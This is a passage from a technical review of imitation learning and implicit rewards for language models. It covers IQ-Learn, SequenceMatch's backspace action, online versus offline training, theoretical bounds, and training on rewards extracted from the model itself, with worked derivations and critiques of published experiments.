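The SFT loss depends only on the policy, so adding a constant to every logit in a state doesn't change the loss, although it does change V and the implied rewards. Wang and colleagues allow for this by writing each logit as a Q-value plus an offset C(s) that depends only on the state. They then assume that C(s) varies less between states than V does, so that the log-sum-exp of the logits can still rank states by value.

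To test the assumption, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on four parts of one dataset. They ran each model on the same step-by-step solutions to maths problems and ranked the steps by log-sum-exp. The four rankings were almost identical, but the models started from the same pretrained weights, so they may have inherited the same offsets. The rankings also correlated positively with those of Zephyr, which has a different base model. This is better evidence that the log-sum-exp reflects a real property of the text, but it doesn't establish that the property is value. It could be, for example, how predictable the next token is.

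The same caution applies to their finding that V(s₀) rises quickly at the start of SFT. They interpret the rise as the implicit reward settling into a reasonable range. But V can also rise because the model becomes more confident, even if the average logit stays the same. For example, logits of 0 and 0 give a V of 0.69, while logits of 1 and −1 give 1.13.

### What the penalty adds offline

The temporal-difference penalty λr² does depend on the level of the logits. Setting the reward r = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) to zero gives

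V(sₜ) = −log π(aₜ|sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

With γ = 1, this makes V(sₜ) the negative log-probability of the rest of the demonstrated response. In the two-token example, V must be 0.551 after A and 0.959 at the prompt, the values that the shifts of −1 and −1.449 produced.

Since the penalty doesn't change the best policy when each prompt has one demonstration, any gain on such data must come from the network's shared weights or the course of training. The penalty may help by giving the network a second task. At each position, the network has to estimate how hard the rest of the response will be as well as predict the next token, which may encourage it to represent more of what comes later in the response. Garg and colleagues offer another interpretation, observing that the offline objective is the same as that of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data, with every reward set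 to zero.

When a prompt has several responses, we can derive from the loss how strongly the penalty affects the best policy, though this derivation is not a published finding. Suppose a prompt has two equally frequent demonstrated responses, each n tokens long and different from the first token onwards. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be their log-probabilities, and let γ be 1.

1. By telescoping, the rewards along response i add up to ℓᵢ + V(s₀).
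2. The two responses share no state after the prompt, so the model can divide each total among the n tokens as it likes. Squares add up to least when the division is even, which gives (ℓᵢ + V(s₀))²/n.
3. The two responses do share V(s₀). The sum of their penalties is smallest when V(s₀) = −(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2.
4. Substituting this value leaves a total penalty of λ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)²/(2n).

The penalty is therefore a multiple of the squared difference between the log-probabilities, so it favours diversity. But SFT alone also has its optimum at an even split when the two responses are equally frequent, so here the penalty only strengthens an existing tendency. If the responses share an opening, the same formula applies, but n counts only the tokens from the point where they diverge.

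Unequal frequencies do move the optimum. For single-token responses with frequencies p and 1 − p, the same argument gives an average penalty of λp(1 − p)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)². With p = 0.9, this reproduces the earlier figures, such as a probability of 87% for the more common response when λ = 0.1. The effect is weaker for longer responses. If the two responses each have 25 tokens and differ from the start, the average penalty is 25 times smaller, and with λ = 0.1 the probability of the more common one falls from 90% to only 89.8%.

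A pull this weak is unlikely to explain the increase in diversity that Wulfmeier and colleagues measured with summaries and worked solutions.

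## Does it help to train on the model's own text?

Offline IQ-Learn never trains a model on the states it reaches through its own mistakes. Online IQ-Learn includes the model's own responses in the loss, which addresses compounding error more directly. The published gains over offline training are small so far, probably because a model that can only add tokens cannot return to the expert's text.

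### Scoring samples without a discriminator

The implicit reward r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′) can score the model's own text as well as the demonstrations, so online IQ-Learn needs no discriminator. In SequenceMatch, Cundy and Ermon extend IQ-Learn's squared penalty to that text and maximise

E_expert[r − r²/4] − E_model[r²/4] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where E_model averages over the model's samples. Apart from the entropy bonus, this minimises the χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and model. For a given policy, the best reward is

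r = 2(ρ_expert − ρ_policy)/(ρ_expert + ρ_policy)

If the model makes a choice three times as often as the expert, the reward r is −1. The reward is −2 for a choice that only the model makes and 2 for one that only the expert makes. GAIL's ideal discriminator D contains the same information, since r = 2 − 4D.

The model's samples affect training only through the penalty. Cundy and Ermon estimate the last term partly from the value differences V(s) − γV(s′) along the sampled text, but over a complete text these differences cancel to leave only the initial value, whatever the model wrote. The penalty pulls Q(s,a) towards γV(s′) for each sampled token, so a low value in one state lowers the logits of the tokens that lead there.

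The formula above gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1, which is far too high for text. Suppose a response is a single token, the expert always writes the same one, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Rewards can differ by at most 4, so the softmax gives the expert's token less than 0.2% of the probability. With a weight of 0.1, the logits can differ by up to 40, and all the other tokens together get less than 0.01%. Cundy and Ermon make the weight adjustable and show that, without deletions, the loss becomes discounted maximum likelihood as the weight approaches zero.

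### A backspace action

SequenceMatch also gives the model an action that deletes the last token, which helps it recover from mistakes. For example, if the model has just written a token that the expert never would, with 20 tokens still to go, carrying on earns −2 per token, or −40 in total, ignoring discounting. Deleting the token earns −2 once, because the expert never deletes anything. The model then returns to text where it can earn rewards near zero. Ending the response early doesn't avoid the loss, because SequenceMatch treats finished text as a state whose reward repeats at every later step.

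Ordinary demonstrations contain no deletions for the model to learn from. Cundy and Ermon therefore insert a wrong token followed by a backspace at random points. At each of these points, the training target is still the correct token, so the model learns to delete the wrong token but not to write it. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, since random tokens appear by themselves during training but not when the model is used.

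Deletions also complicate training. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, processes all positions of a demonstration in one pass, and each position can see everything before it. After a deletion, later positions would still see the deleted token. SequenceMatch solves this by replacing the backspace in the input with a copy of the last surviving token. It then hides both the deleted token and the original of the copied one from that position onwards. Suppose the demonstration is "It is raining" and the inserted token is "has":

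| Input token | Text visible to the network | Target |
|---|---|---|
| It | It | is |
| has | It has | backspace |
| It (copy) | It | is |
| is | It is | raining |

The copy keeps the position number of the original, so the network continues as if the mistake had never happened. During generation, the program discards the results it stored for the deleted token, which takes almost no computation. Cundy and Ermon show that adding one token and deleting one or more are the only edits that don't require recomputing part of the text.

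The training procedure has four steps:

1. Train on likelihood alone, for 1,000 steps on general text or 10,000 on arithmetic.
2. Have the model generate sequences and store them in a replay buffer that holds 1,000. Training uses each one about eight times before a newer sequence replaces it.
3. Compute the SequenceMatch loss on a batch of demonstrations and a batch from the buffer.
4. Over 2,000 steps, shift the weight from the likelihood loss to the SequenceMatch loss, until likelihood has a weight of 0.2.

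The buffer saves time because the model doesn't have to generate new text at every step. The value differences cancel for samples from any policy, so they still cancel on older samples. But the penalty is defined for the current policy, so older samples only approximate it. Even with the buffer, an update on long text took about five times as long as an ordinary update.

### The SequenceMatch experiments

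Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7B by training small additional matrices while keeping most of the original weights fixed. For text generation, they used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each model received 256-token prompts and generated another 256 tokens. The main measure was MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text and equals 1 when the two are identical.

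| Method | MAUVE | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.56 | 6.99 |
| Maximum likelihood, contrastive sampling | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.35 | not given |
| Maximum likelihood plus unlikelihood loss | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.57 | 7.10 |
| Maximum likelihood plus backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.56 | 7.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.56 | 7.13 |

SequenceMatch had the best MAUVE score, although it was slightly worse at predicting real text. The unlikelihood loss, which had the second-best score, also trains on the model's own samples but only penalises repetition in them. The gap between their scores is no larger than the error bars, which come from two sets of evaluation samples and not from repeated training runs. Adding the backspace to maximum likelihood gave no benefit. The paper doesn't test the SequenceMatch loss without the backspace, so it is unclear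 whether the loss would be enough on its own.

The model learned to use the backspace sensibly. When Cundy and Ermon added a random token to the end of a few prompts, the model deleted all of these tokens except "operations", which fitted the sentence. It continued that prompt with "manager".

The main arithmetic task was to add or subtract numbers in different bases, with 5,000 training questions and 200 test questions. SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy and outperformed both ordinary maximum likelihood and likelihood training on examples with inserted errors, though the scores for these baselines appear only in a plot. The advantage was small when the demonstrations contained no inserted errors. Inserting wrong digits helped more than inserting random tokens, and at high noise levels it also improved the likelihood model, so some of the benefit comes from the altered data rather than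 the loss.

The choice of divergence also mattered. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the same settings, accuracy was only 60% and the gradients often spiked. This happened because this version of the loss becomes infinite when an implicit reward falls below −log 2, so Cundy and Ermon had to replace part of the function with a straight line.

The paper also tests whether the model can recover from errors, using four partial answers with wrong digits planted in them. The model deleted the wrong digits each time. The paper counts three of the final answers as correct, but at most two of the answers it prints are right. In base 8, for example, 4354 + 33 is 4407, but the model wrote 4417. Recognising an error may be easier for the model than working out the right answer.

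Gains on other tasks were less certain. With errors inserted at a rate of 20%, SequenceMatch got 56% of multiplication problems right, compared with 49% for maximum likelihood and 50% for likelihood training with inserted errors. On English-to-French translation, SequenceMatch had a BLEU score of 36 ± 4, compared with 31 ± 2 for maximum likelihood and 34 ± 2 for likelihood training with inserted errors. Every model scored below 10% on finding prime factors.

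### Mixing samples into both distributions

Wulfmeier and colleagues developed an online variant of IQ-Learn without a backspace. It mixes a share α of sampled text into both sides of the comparison, so that training minimises the divergence between

(1 − α)ρ_policy + αρ_samples and (1 − α)ρ_expert + αρ_samples

If the samples come from the current policy, the first mixture is ρ_policy. With α = ½, the χ² divergence then equals SequenceMatch's up to a constant factor. A smaller α puts more weight on the expert. Text that the expert would never write is twice as frequent under the policy as under the mixture at α = ½, and ten times as frequent at α = 0.1. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe this as a relaxation, because the policy can partly match the samples when the expert is too hard to match.

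The likelihood term in the resulting loss still uses only demonstrations, while the squared penalty uses both demonstrations and the model's own samples. The model therefore isn't rewarded simply for repeating what it wrote.

On GSM8K with T5-base, online training barely improved accuracy over the offline version but clearly increased the diversity of the answers. These results, too, appear only in plots. Whether the extra diversity justifies the compute needed for sampling depends on what the developer wants to do with the model next.

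In the translation experiments with PaLM 2, the best BLEU score on the development set was 29.20 without samples, 29.43 with α = 0.1 and 29.46 with α = 0.2. On the test set, the same three settings scored 34.63, 34.50 and 34.54, so sampling brought no measurable improvement.

The same results also give a rough idea of the noise. Samples shouldn't affect the loss when λ is 0, so the three runs with that setting should perform alike. They scored 26.92, 27.43 and 27.10 on the development set, a range of 0.51, perhaps because mixing changed the number of demonstrations in each batch. The differences between online and offline training are smaller than this range, but the gain over SFT is much larger, at about 2 points.

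### Why a mistake in text is hard to undo

Wulfmeier and colleagues use a toy problem to explain why sampling helped so little. An agent has to move along a row of states from a start to a goal. At each step it has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what it chose, which can push it out of the row. In one version it can return by choosing the right action, and in the other it can't. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so they never show how to return.

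Online IQ-Learn beat the offline version by more than 11% in success rate when it was possible to go back, because the agent could discover the way back on its own. Otherwise, the difference was within the margin of error. This fits the result from Garg and colleagues' 100-step environment.

Ordinary text generation resembles the version without a return. Many sequences of moves can bring a robot to the same place, but only one sequence of tokens can produce a given piece of text. If the model writes "It has" where every demonstration has "It is", every later state contains "It has", so none of them appears in the demonstrations. In the mixture objective, every choice from there on earns the same reward of −2. The model can learn from the reward to avoid "has", but it can learn which continuation is best after "has" only by generalising from the demonstrations.

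A model can write a wrong step in a long response, correct it, and go on to the right answer. The wrong step stays in the text, so the model hasn't returned to a demonstrated state, but it may still have completed the task. Whether the mistake counts as undone therefore depends on the reward. Foster and colleagues capture this with a recoverability parameter, defined as the most that a single wrong action can reduce the expected reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. One wrong token can eliminate the entire reward when only exact agreement with the expert counts, but may barely reduce it when only the final answer counts.

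A reward inferred from polished solutions is closer to the first case, because the demonstrations contain no corrections. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections would make such text part of the expert's distribution, but ordinary imitation would also teach the model to make the mistakes. SequenceMatch avoids this by keeping the correct token as the target wherever it inserts an error. The same technique could work for corrections written out in words, with the wrong steps kept in the context but excluded from the likelihood loss. None of the experiments described here tests online IQ-Learn on models that write out corrections, and Wulfmeier and colleagues restrict their argument to single-turn generation.

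### When does likelihood training suffice?

Foster and colleagues give the strongest theoretical case for staying offline. In their work, an "online" learner can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. Such a learner is more powerful than online IQ-Learn, which samples the model's text but gets no expert advice on it.

If the expert always makes the same choice in a given state and the learner's set of policies Π includes the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood loses at most

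8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

in expected reward, where n is the number of demonstrations and the total reward of a response lies between 0 and R. With R = 1, log|Π| = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the loss is at most 0.083. This holds for responses of 10 tokens or 10,000, provided that longer responses don't require a larger Π. Sharing the same weights across positions, as transformers do, helps to satisfy that condition.

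They also construct a problem with only two candidate policies in which no method, online or offline, can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. This holds even though the learner can query the expert, can recover from mistakes and knows how actions change the state. Interaction therefore can't improve the guarantee for every set of policies, though it may still help with particular ones.

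The numbers in the example make the bound look more practical than it is. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, log|Π| might reach about 78 billion, which makes the bound useless as a forecast. The bound is still important because it doesn't grow with length. Experts on text are also seldom deterministic, since most prompts have several good responses. For non-deterministic experts, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every token carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the length, and querying the expert doesn't remove this requirement in general.

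The assumption that Π includes the expert is the most doubtful one for language models. Foster and colleagues can relax it and still get a bound that doesn't depend on length, but then some policy in Π must be close to the expert in χ² divergence over whole responses. This is difficult because small errors compound across tokens. If each token independently contributes a divergence of 0.001, the total over 1,000 tokens is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7. Later work by Rohatgi and colleagues drops the assumption and finds errors that grow with length, which is the most direct challenge to the optimistic result.

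Foster and colleagues' experiments gave mixed results. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss in reward didn't grow as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. On the task closest to language, in which a small GPT-2-style model had to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and as evidence they show that the expert's weights also grew with length. This evidence is indirect, because weight size is only a proxy for complexity.

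Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first step is very complicated, but correcting a bad first step is easy. An offline learner has to imitate the complicated step, while an online learner can ask how to correct it and needs far fewer demonstrations. In another, the learner can tell which policy the expert is following from a state that the expert never visits. They concede that these examples are contrived. The first also depends on expert advice about the learner's own mistakes, which sampling alone doesn't provide.

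### Can samples help without new information?

The model's samples contain no new information about the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and ask why reinforcement learning so often beats direct training on the same data. They agree that learning to recover from mistakes is a doubtful explanation for this advantage in language models that can't backtrack.

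SPIN trains the model to prefer demonstrations to its own samples. One theorem shows that if the loss is linear in the log-probabilities, the samples have no effect on average. For example, if a model writes "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, a sampled "yes" changes the logit for "yes" by an amount proportional to 0.1, and a sampled "no" changes it by −0.9 in the same units. Multiplying each change by its frequency gives 0.09 and −0.09, which cancel. This leaves only the ordinary SFT gradient, whatever kind of policy the model can represent. Samples can therefore change the result only through a nonlinear term, such as the squared penalty in online IQ-Learn.

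Swamy and colleagues also prove that training a reward model on preferences and then optimising it gives the same policy as maximum likelihood on those preferences. The result assumes that optimisation is exact and that reward models can represent the same functions as policies. Its simplest version has no reference policy.

They trained Pythia models to summarise posts with an offline and an online method, both using DPO. The offline method trained directly on human preferences. The online method first trained a reward model on the same preferences, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. In practice, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher in tests with different amounts of preference data. Nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that more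 samples simply make optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, though they present it as the hypothesis that best survived their tests, not as proven. A network can learn a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If this is right, the online method's advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the online method improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. It also brought no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge could compute only by knowing the reference.

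This explanation counts against online IQ-Learn. A Q-function has to predict the consequences of each token, and its softmax is the policy, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Swamy and colleagues make this point about DPO, but it applies equally to IQ-Learn. By merging the reward and the policy, IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training but may lose the advantage of learning a simpler reward first.

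However, their experiments use preferences, and they support the extension to demonstrations mainly by citing other work. They cite Wulfmeier and colleagues, among others, as evidence that interactive training beats SFT, but most of the improvement in that paper came from the offline method.

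## Can the implicit reward be read out and used?

One forward pass over a prompt and a response gives all the logits needed to compute the implicit reward of every token, r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). This works for any model that ends in a softmax, even one with random weights, so being able to compute the rewards doesn't show that they are useful. They also need to separate good responses from bad ones and improve a model that trains on them.

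### What the numbers determine

With γ = 1, the reward for a token is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The difference V(s) − V(s′) is a shaping term, meaning the change in some function of the state. When these terms are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward for a response y to a prompt x is log π(y|x) + V(s₀). In the earlier two-token example, the log-probability is −0.959 and the prompt's value is 2.408, so the total reward is 1.449.

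Two responses to the same prompt share V(s₀), so the implicit reward ranks them as the model's probabilities do. Comparisons between prompts are unreliable after SFT because SFT leaves the level of V undetermined. The reward of an individual token isn't unique either. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a shaping term never changes the optimal policy, so many ways of dividing the total among the tokens describe the same behaviour. The simplest uses log π(a|s) alone. Unlike the formula with V, it doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the logits in a state.

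In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret logits as Q-values in DPO, which learns from preferences. DPO's reward for a token is β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), where π_ref is the model before preference training and β sets how strongly DPO keeps the new model close to it. They prove that this form can represent any token-level reward up to shaping. They also show that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one when γ = 1, a case that Garg and colleagues' proof left out. For text, this follows from working backwards from the end marker. No reward comes after it, so the last token's reward fixes its Q-value. The Q-values in that state fix V, which together with the previous token's reward fixes the Q-value one step earlier. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well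 behaved.

An example from Rafailov and colleagues suggests that implicit token rewards can locate errors. They trained Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token rewards were lower at the altered words and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger tests.

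Rafailov and colleagues also searched for responses with a high implicit reward. Beam search with five candidates improved the win rate by 10 to 15%, but with more candidates the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation, in which optimising a learned reward too far makes the responses worse.

### Correlation with task scores

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from demonstrations track quality. They had PaLM 2 models generate responses to the validation prompts, added up the implicit rewards of each response, and compared the totals with ordinary task scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated:

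| Task and score | Online IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K, accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The IQ-Learn models mixed in a 10% share of their own samples (α = 0.1), with λ = 0.5 for TLDR and 0.1 for the other tasks. Wulfmeier and colleagues report that these samples were important for consistent correlations on all tasks, and that the correlation on WMT22 rose with λ. They suggest that the correlation on GSM8K was low because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every token of the working.

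The sharp contrast with SFT may exaggerate the difference in what the models learned about quality. The correlations cover whole validation sets, so they compare responses to different prompts, and V(s₀) affects these comparisons. Under SFT, V(s₀) can add a large arbitrary amount to the totals for some prompts and not others, whereas IQ-Learn's penalty constrains it. If γ is 1, two models with the same policy would rank the responses to any single prompt identically, yet one could show a strong correlation across prompts and the other none.

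A correlation across prompts can also arise because some prompts are easier than others. A reward that was higher for easy articles would correlate with ROUGE even if it didn't score good summaries of an article above bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that separates good and bad responses to the same prompt. Sampling several responses per prompt and computing the correlation within each prompt would test this directly.

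### Training on the extracted reward

*Beyond Imitation* goes a step further and trains a policy on the reward it extracts from SFT. The method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, uses two saved copies of the model, one from the end of SFT and one from halfway through. The reward for a token is

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

so a token earns a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. The procedure has six steps:

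1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations, saving it halfway and at the end.
2. Freeze both copies, and start a new policy from the final one.
3. Have the policy write a response to each prompt in a batch, using the same prompts as in SFT.
4. Compute r̂ for every token the policy wrote.
5. Give each token a return equal to the sum of r̂ from that token to the end of the response, without discounting.
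6. Change the policy to make each token more likely in proportion to its return, then repeat from step 3 with new samples.

Step 6 is REINFORCE, which is one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms and doesn't need a value network. The implementation adds clipping and a very weak KL penalty for stability.

The experiments used four pretrained models and 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset whose demonstrations come largely from other language models. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of the SFT model, with a tie counting as half a win. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, where 50% means no improvement over SFT:

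| Base model | Full method | Whole reward given at the end | V kept in the reward | No checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

On AlpacaEval and on prompts from the LIMA dataset, the full method won 57% to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than SFT. On Arena-Hard, with every base model, it also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other ways of training on demonstrations and the model's own samples. The paper gives no error bars.

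On three of the four models, giving the whole reward at the end instead of a separate reward to each token lowered scores by at most 2.2 points. Theory predicts a small difference, because a token can't affect the rewards that came before it. Including those rewards in its return makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its average. The 10.9-point gap on Mistral is therefore probably due to unstable training.

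The results in the column with V kept are harder to explain. The paper proves that V doesn't change the average gradient either, and its formula for this variant, log π_SFT + V(s) − V(s′), also lacks the checkpoint term. By that proof, the variant should perform like the one without a checkpoint, but its win rate was 8 to 13 points higher. Perhaps the variant did include the checkpoint, or perhaps noise and the treatment of endings had a large effect.

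### How the checkpoint removes a length bias

With log π_SFT as the reward, each additional token can only lower the total, because log-probabilities are never positive. Suppose a model gives each token of a good 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 and gives an empty answer 1% of the time. The good answer's total reward is 100 × log 0.9 ≈ −10.5 and the empty answer's is log 0.01 ≈ −4.6, so training on this reward would teach the model to write nothing.

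Now suppose the halfway checkpoint gave each token of the good answer a probability of 0.89 and the empty answer a probability of 0.02. After subtraction, the good answer's reward is 1.1 and the empty answer's is −0.7. Most of the penalty for length appears in both models and cancels.

The cancellation is incomplete, and what remains can favour long answers. When training begins, the policy is still π_SFT, so its average reward in any state is KL(π_SFT‖π_half), which is never negative. Each further token adds to the expected total, much as GAIL's positive rewards did. The paper doesn't report average response length or correct its win rates for length. Since GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers, as Rafailov and colleagues mention, some of the measured gain could come from length.

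### Where can the gains come from?

Training a model on its own reward should, in theory, achieve nothing. The following derivation isn't a published result, but it needs only the definitions above. Take log π_SFT as the reward and add a full entropy bonus, as maximum-entropy IRL does. The policy then maximises

E_π[log π_SFT(y|x)] + H(π) = −KL(π‖π_SFT)

The optimal policy is therefore π_SFT, the policy training started from. Keeping V in the reward only adds V(s₀), which the policy can't change. Any gain requires changing this setup, and Dense-Path REINFORCE changes it in two ways.

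The objective has no entropy bonus, so the optimal policy always produces the response most probable under π_SFT. Adding a bonus with a weight τ below 1 still sharpens the distribution, because the optimal policy is then proportional to π_SFT(y|x)^(1/τ). If two responses have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. This sharpening resembles lowering the sampling temperature, but it acts on whole responses instead of single tokens.

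Subtracting the checkpoint also makes the policy extrapolate from the changes that SFT made. With a KL penalty of weight τ towards π_SFT, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_SFT(y|x) · (π_SFT(y|x)/π_half(y|x))^(1/τ)

Suppose SFT ended with the same probabilities, 60% for the first response and 40% for the second, but the halfway checkpoint gave them 70% and 30%. Sharpening alone would favour the first response, but extrapolation favours the second because its probability was rising. At τ = 0.1, the policy writes the second response 98% of the time.

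The experiments use a KL weight of 0.00001, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. If the penalty is measured from π_SFT, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on whichever response's probability grew by the largest factor, however rare that response is. A response that went from one in a billion to one in a million would get a reward of 6.9, while one that went from 30% to 40% would get only 0.3. The fully optimised policy would probably write strange text. The method must therefore rely on small updates and on stopping well before the optimum, which is consistent with the over-optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues saw with wide beam search.

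Shaping justifies log π_SFT as a reward, but on Arena-Hard that reward made all four models worse than SFT. The reward that worked, r̂, also subtracts log π_half, which isn't shaping because log π_half(y|x) depends on the response. Up to shaping, r̂ is the final model's implicit reward minus the checkpoint's, so it measures how the model changed between the checkpoint and the end of training. Moving the checkpoint earlier or later than about halfway reduced the gains, so the result depends on which changes the method amplifies.

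Token-level sharpening alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because on the LIMA prompts the trained models beat SFT across a range of temperatures, including low ones that sharpen both models' distributions. A useful control would extrapolate during generation by multiplying SFT's token probabilities by a power of π_SFT/π_half and rescaling them to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues discuss decoding methods of this form, which need no reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* doesn't include such a control, so we can't tell how much its training stage adds beyond extrapolation during generation.

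### Endogenous rewards

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the bolder claim that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. Their "endogenous reward" is the implicit reward Q(s,a) − V(s′), with an adjustable entropy weight α. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not be enough to recover the true reward, so their guarantee concerns comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

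On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time on average, with no further training. The best of the four trained reward models in the comparison scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was correct gave 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat but only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, where the best trained model scored 60.6% and 54.5%. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

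Changing the system prompt changed what the reward scored highly. With a prompt for academic readers, it matched academic readers' preferences 76.9% of the time and entertainment readers' preferences 52.6% of the time. With a prompt for entertainment readers, it matched academic readers 30.4% of the time and entertainment readers 72.1%. This flexibility could be valuable, but the test used an instruction-tuned model, and developers usually train such models on human preferences as well as demonstrations. The test therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produces a good judge.

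Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about training on this reward. Let H be the response length and ε the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any state. Their bound on the expected loss in true reward grows with H²ε for the original model but only with Hε after reinforcement learning. They interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning removes compounding errors.

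The theorem is weaker than it sounds. ε is small only if the model stays accurate after its own mistakes, which demonstrations don't ensure. The comparison also depends on leaving out the entropy bonus, although Li and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal with the bonus included. If we count the bonus when measuring the loss, the original model π loses exactly α·KL(π‖π_expert), which is at most αHε, so its bound is already linear in H. They argue that a second round of training would change nothing because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward. With the entropy bonus included, the same argument applies to the first round.

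The first round did help in practice. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. In their printed example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Sharpening would produce this kind of change. The experiment did not compare this training with training on another reward or with simply lowering the temperature, and Li and colleagues describe the results as initial.

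### Why implicit reward models often generalise worse

Comparing a Qwen model with reward models built on other networks and data doesn't isolate the effect of an implicit reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more controlled comparison between explicit and implicit reward models trained from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. The explicit model computes its reward from the network's final internal representation of the whole response. The implicit model uses β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), as DPO does.

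They trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds, and measured how often each ranked the better response higher. The explicit models were more accurate on new examples from the same dataset and on versions with paraphrased or translated responses. On maths and code, which were outside the training data, the implicit models did as well or better.

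Razin and colleagues reject the proposed explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the implicit model couldn't generate a single valid route.

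This is possible because the reward depends on how much training changed a probability, not on the probability itself. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a chance of one in a trillion could stay below three in a trillion. This result challenges an assumption behind Swamy and colleagues' explanation, that an implicit reward is as hard to learn as a policy. But the result depends on having a reference model. If the reward were log π alone, a model that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would also have a correct answer as its most probable one.

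Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit models depend too much on the exact tokens. Training an explicit model to prefer one answer also raises its score for other answers with a similar internal representation, which often means a similar meaning. Training an implicit model instead raises the probability of particular tokens, so increasing the reward for "The total is four" may leave the reward for "It comes to 4" unchanged, or even lower it. Their analysis of how the rewards change during training supports this explanation, as do the results on paraphrases and translations, which change the tokens but keep the meaning.

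These experiments used preferences, so they apply to rewards from demonstrations only by analogy. The analogy is close for Dense-Path REINFORCE, whose reward has the same form, with β = 1 and the halfway checkpoint as the reference. *AgentRM* (2025) compared explicit reward models, implicit ones and a language model acting as judge on tasks for AI agents, and the explicit models also did best there. Researchers have remained interested in inferring a separate reward. For example, *rePIRL* (ICML 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to train a model that scores the steps of a solution.

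### What can people inspect without a reward model?

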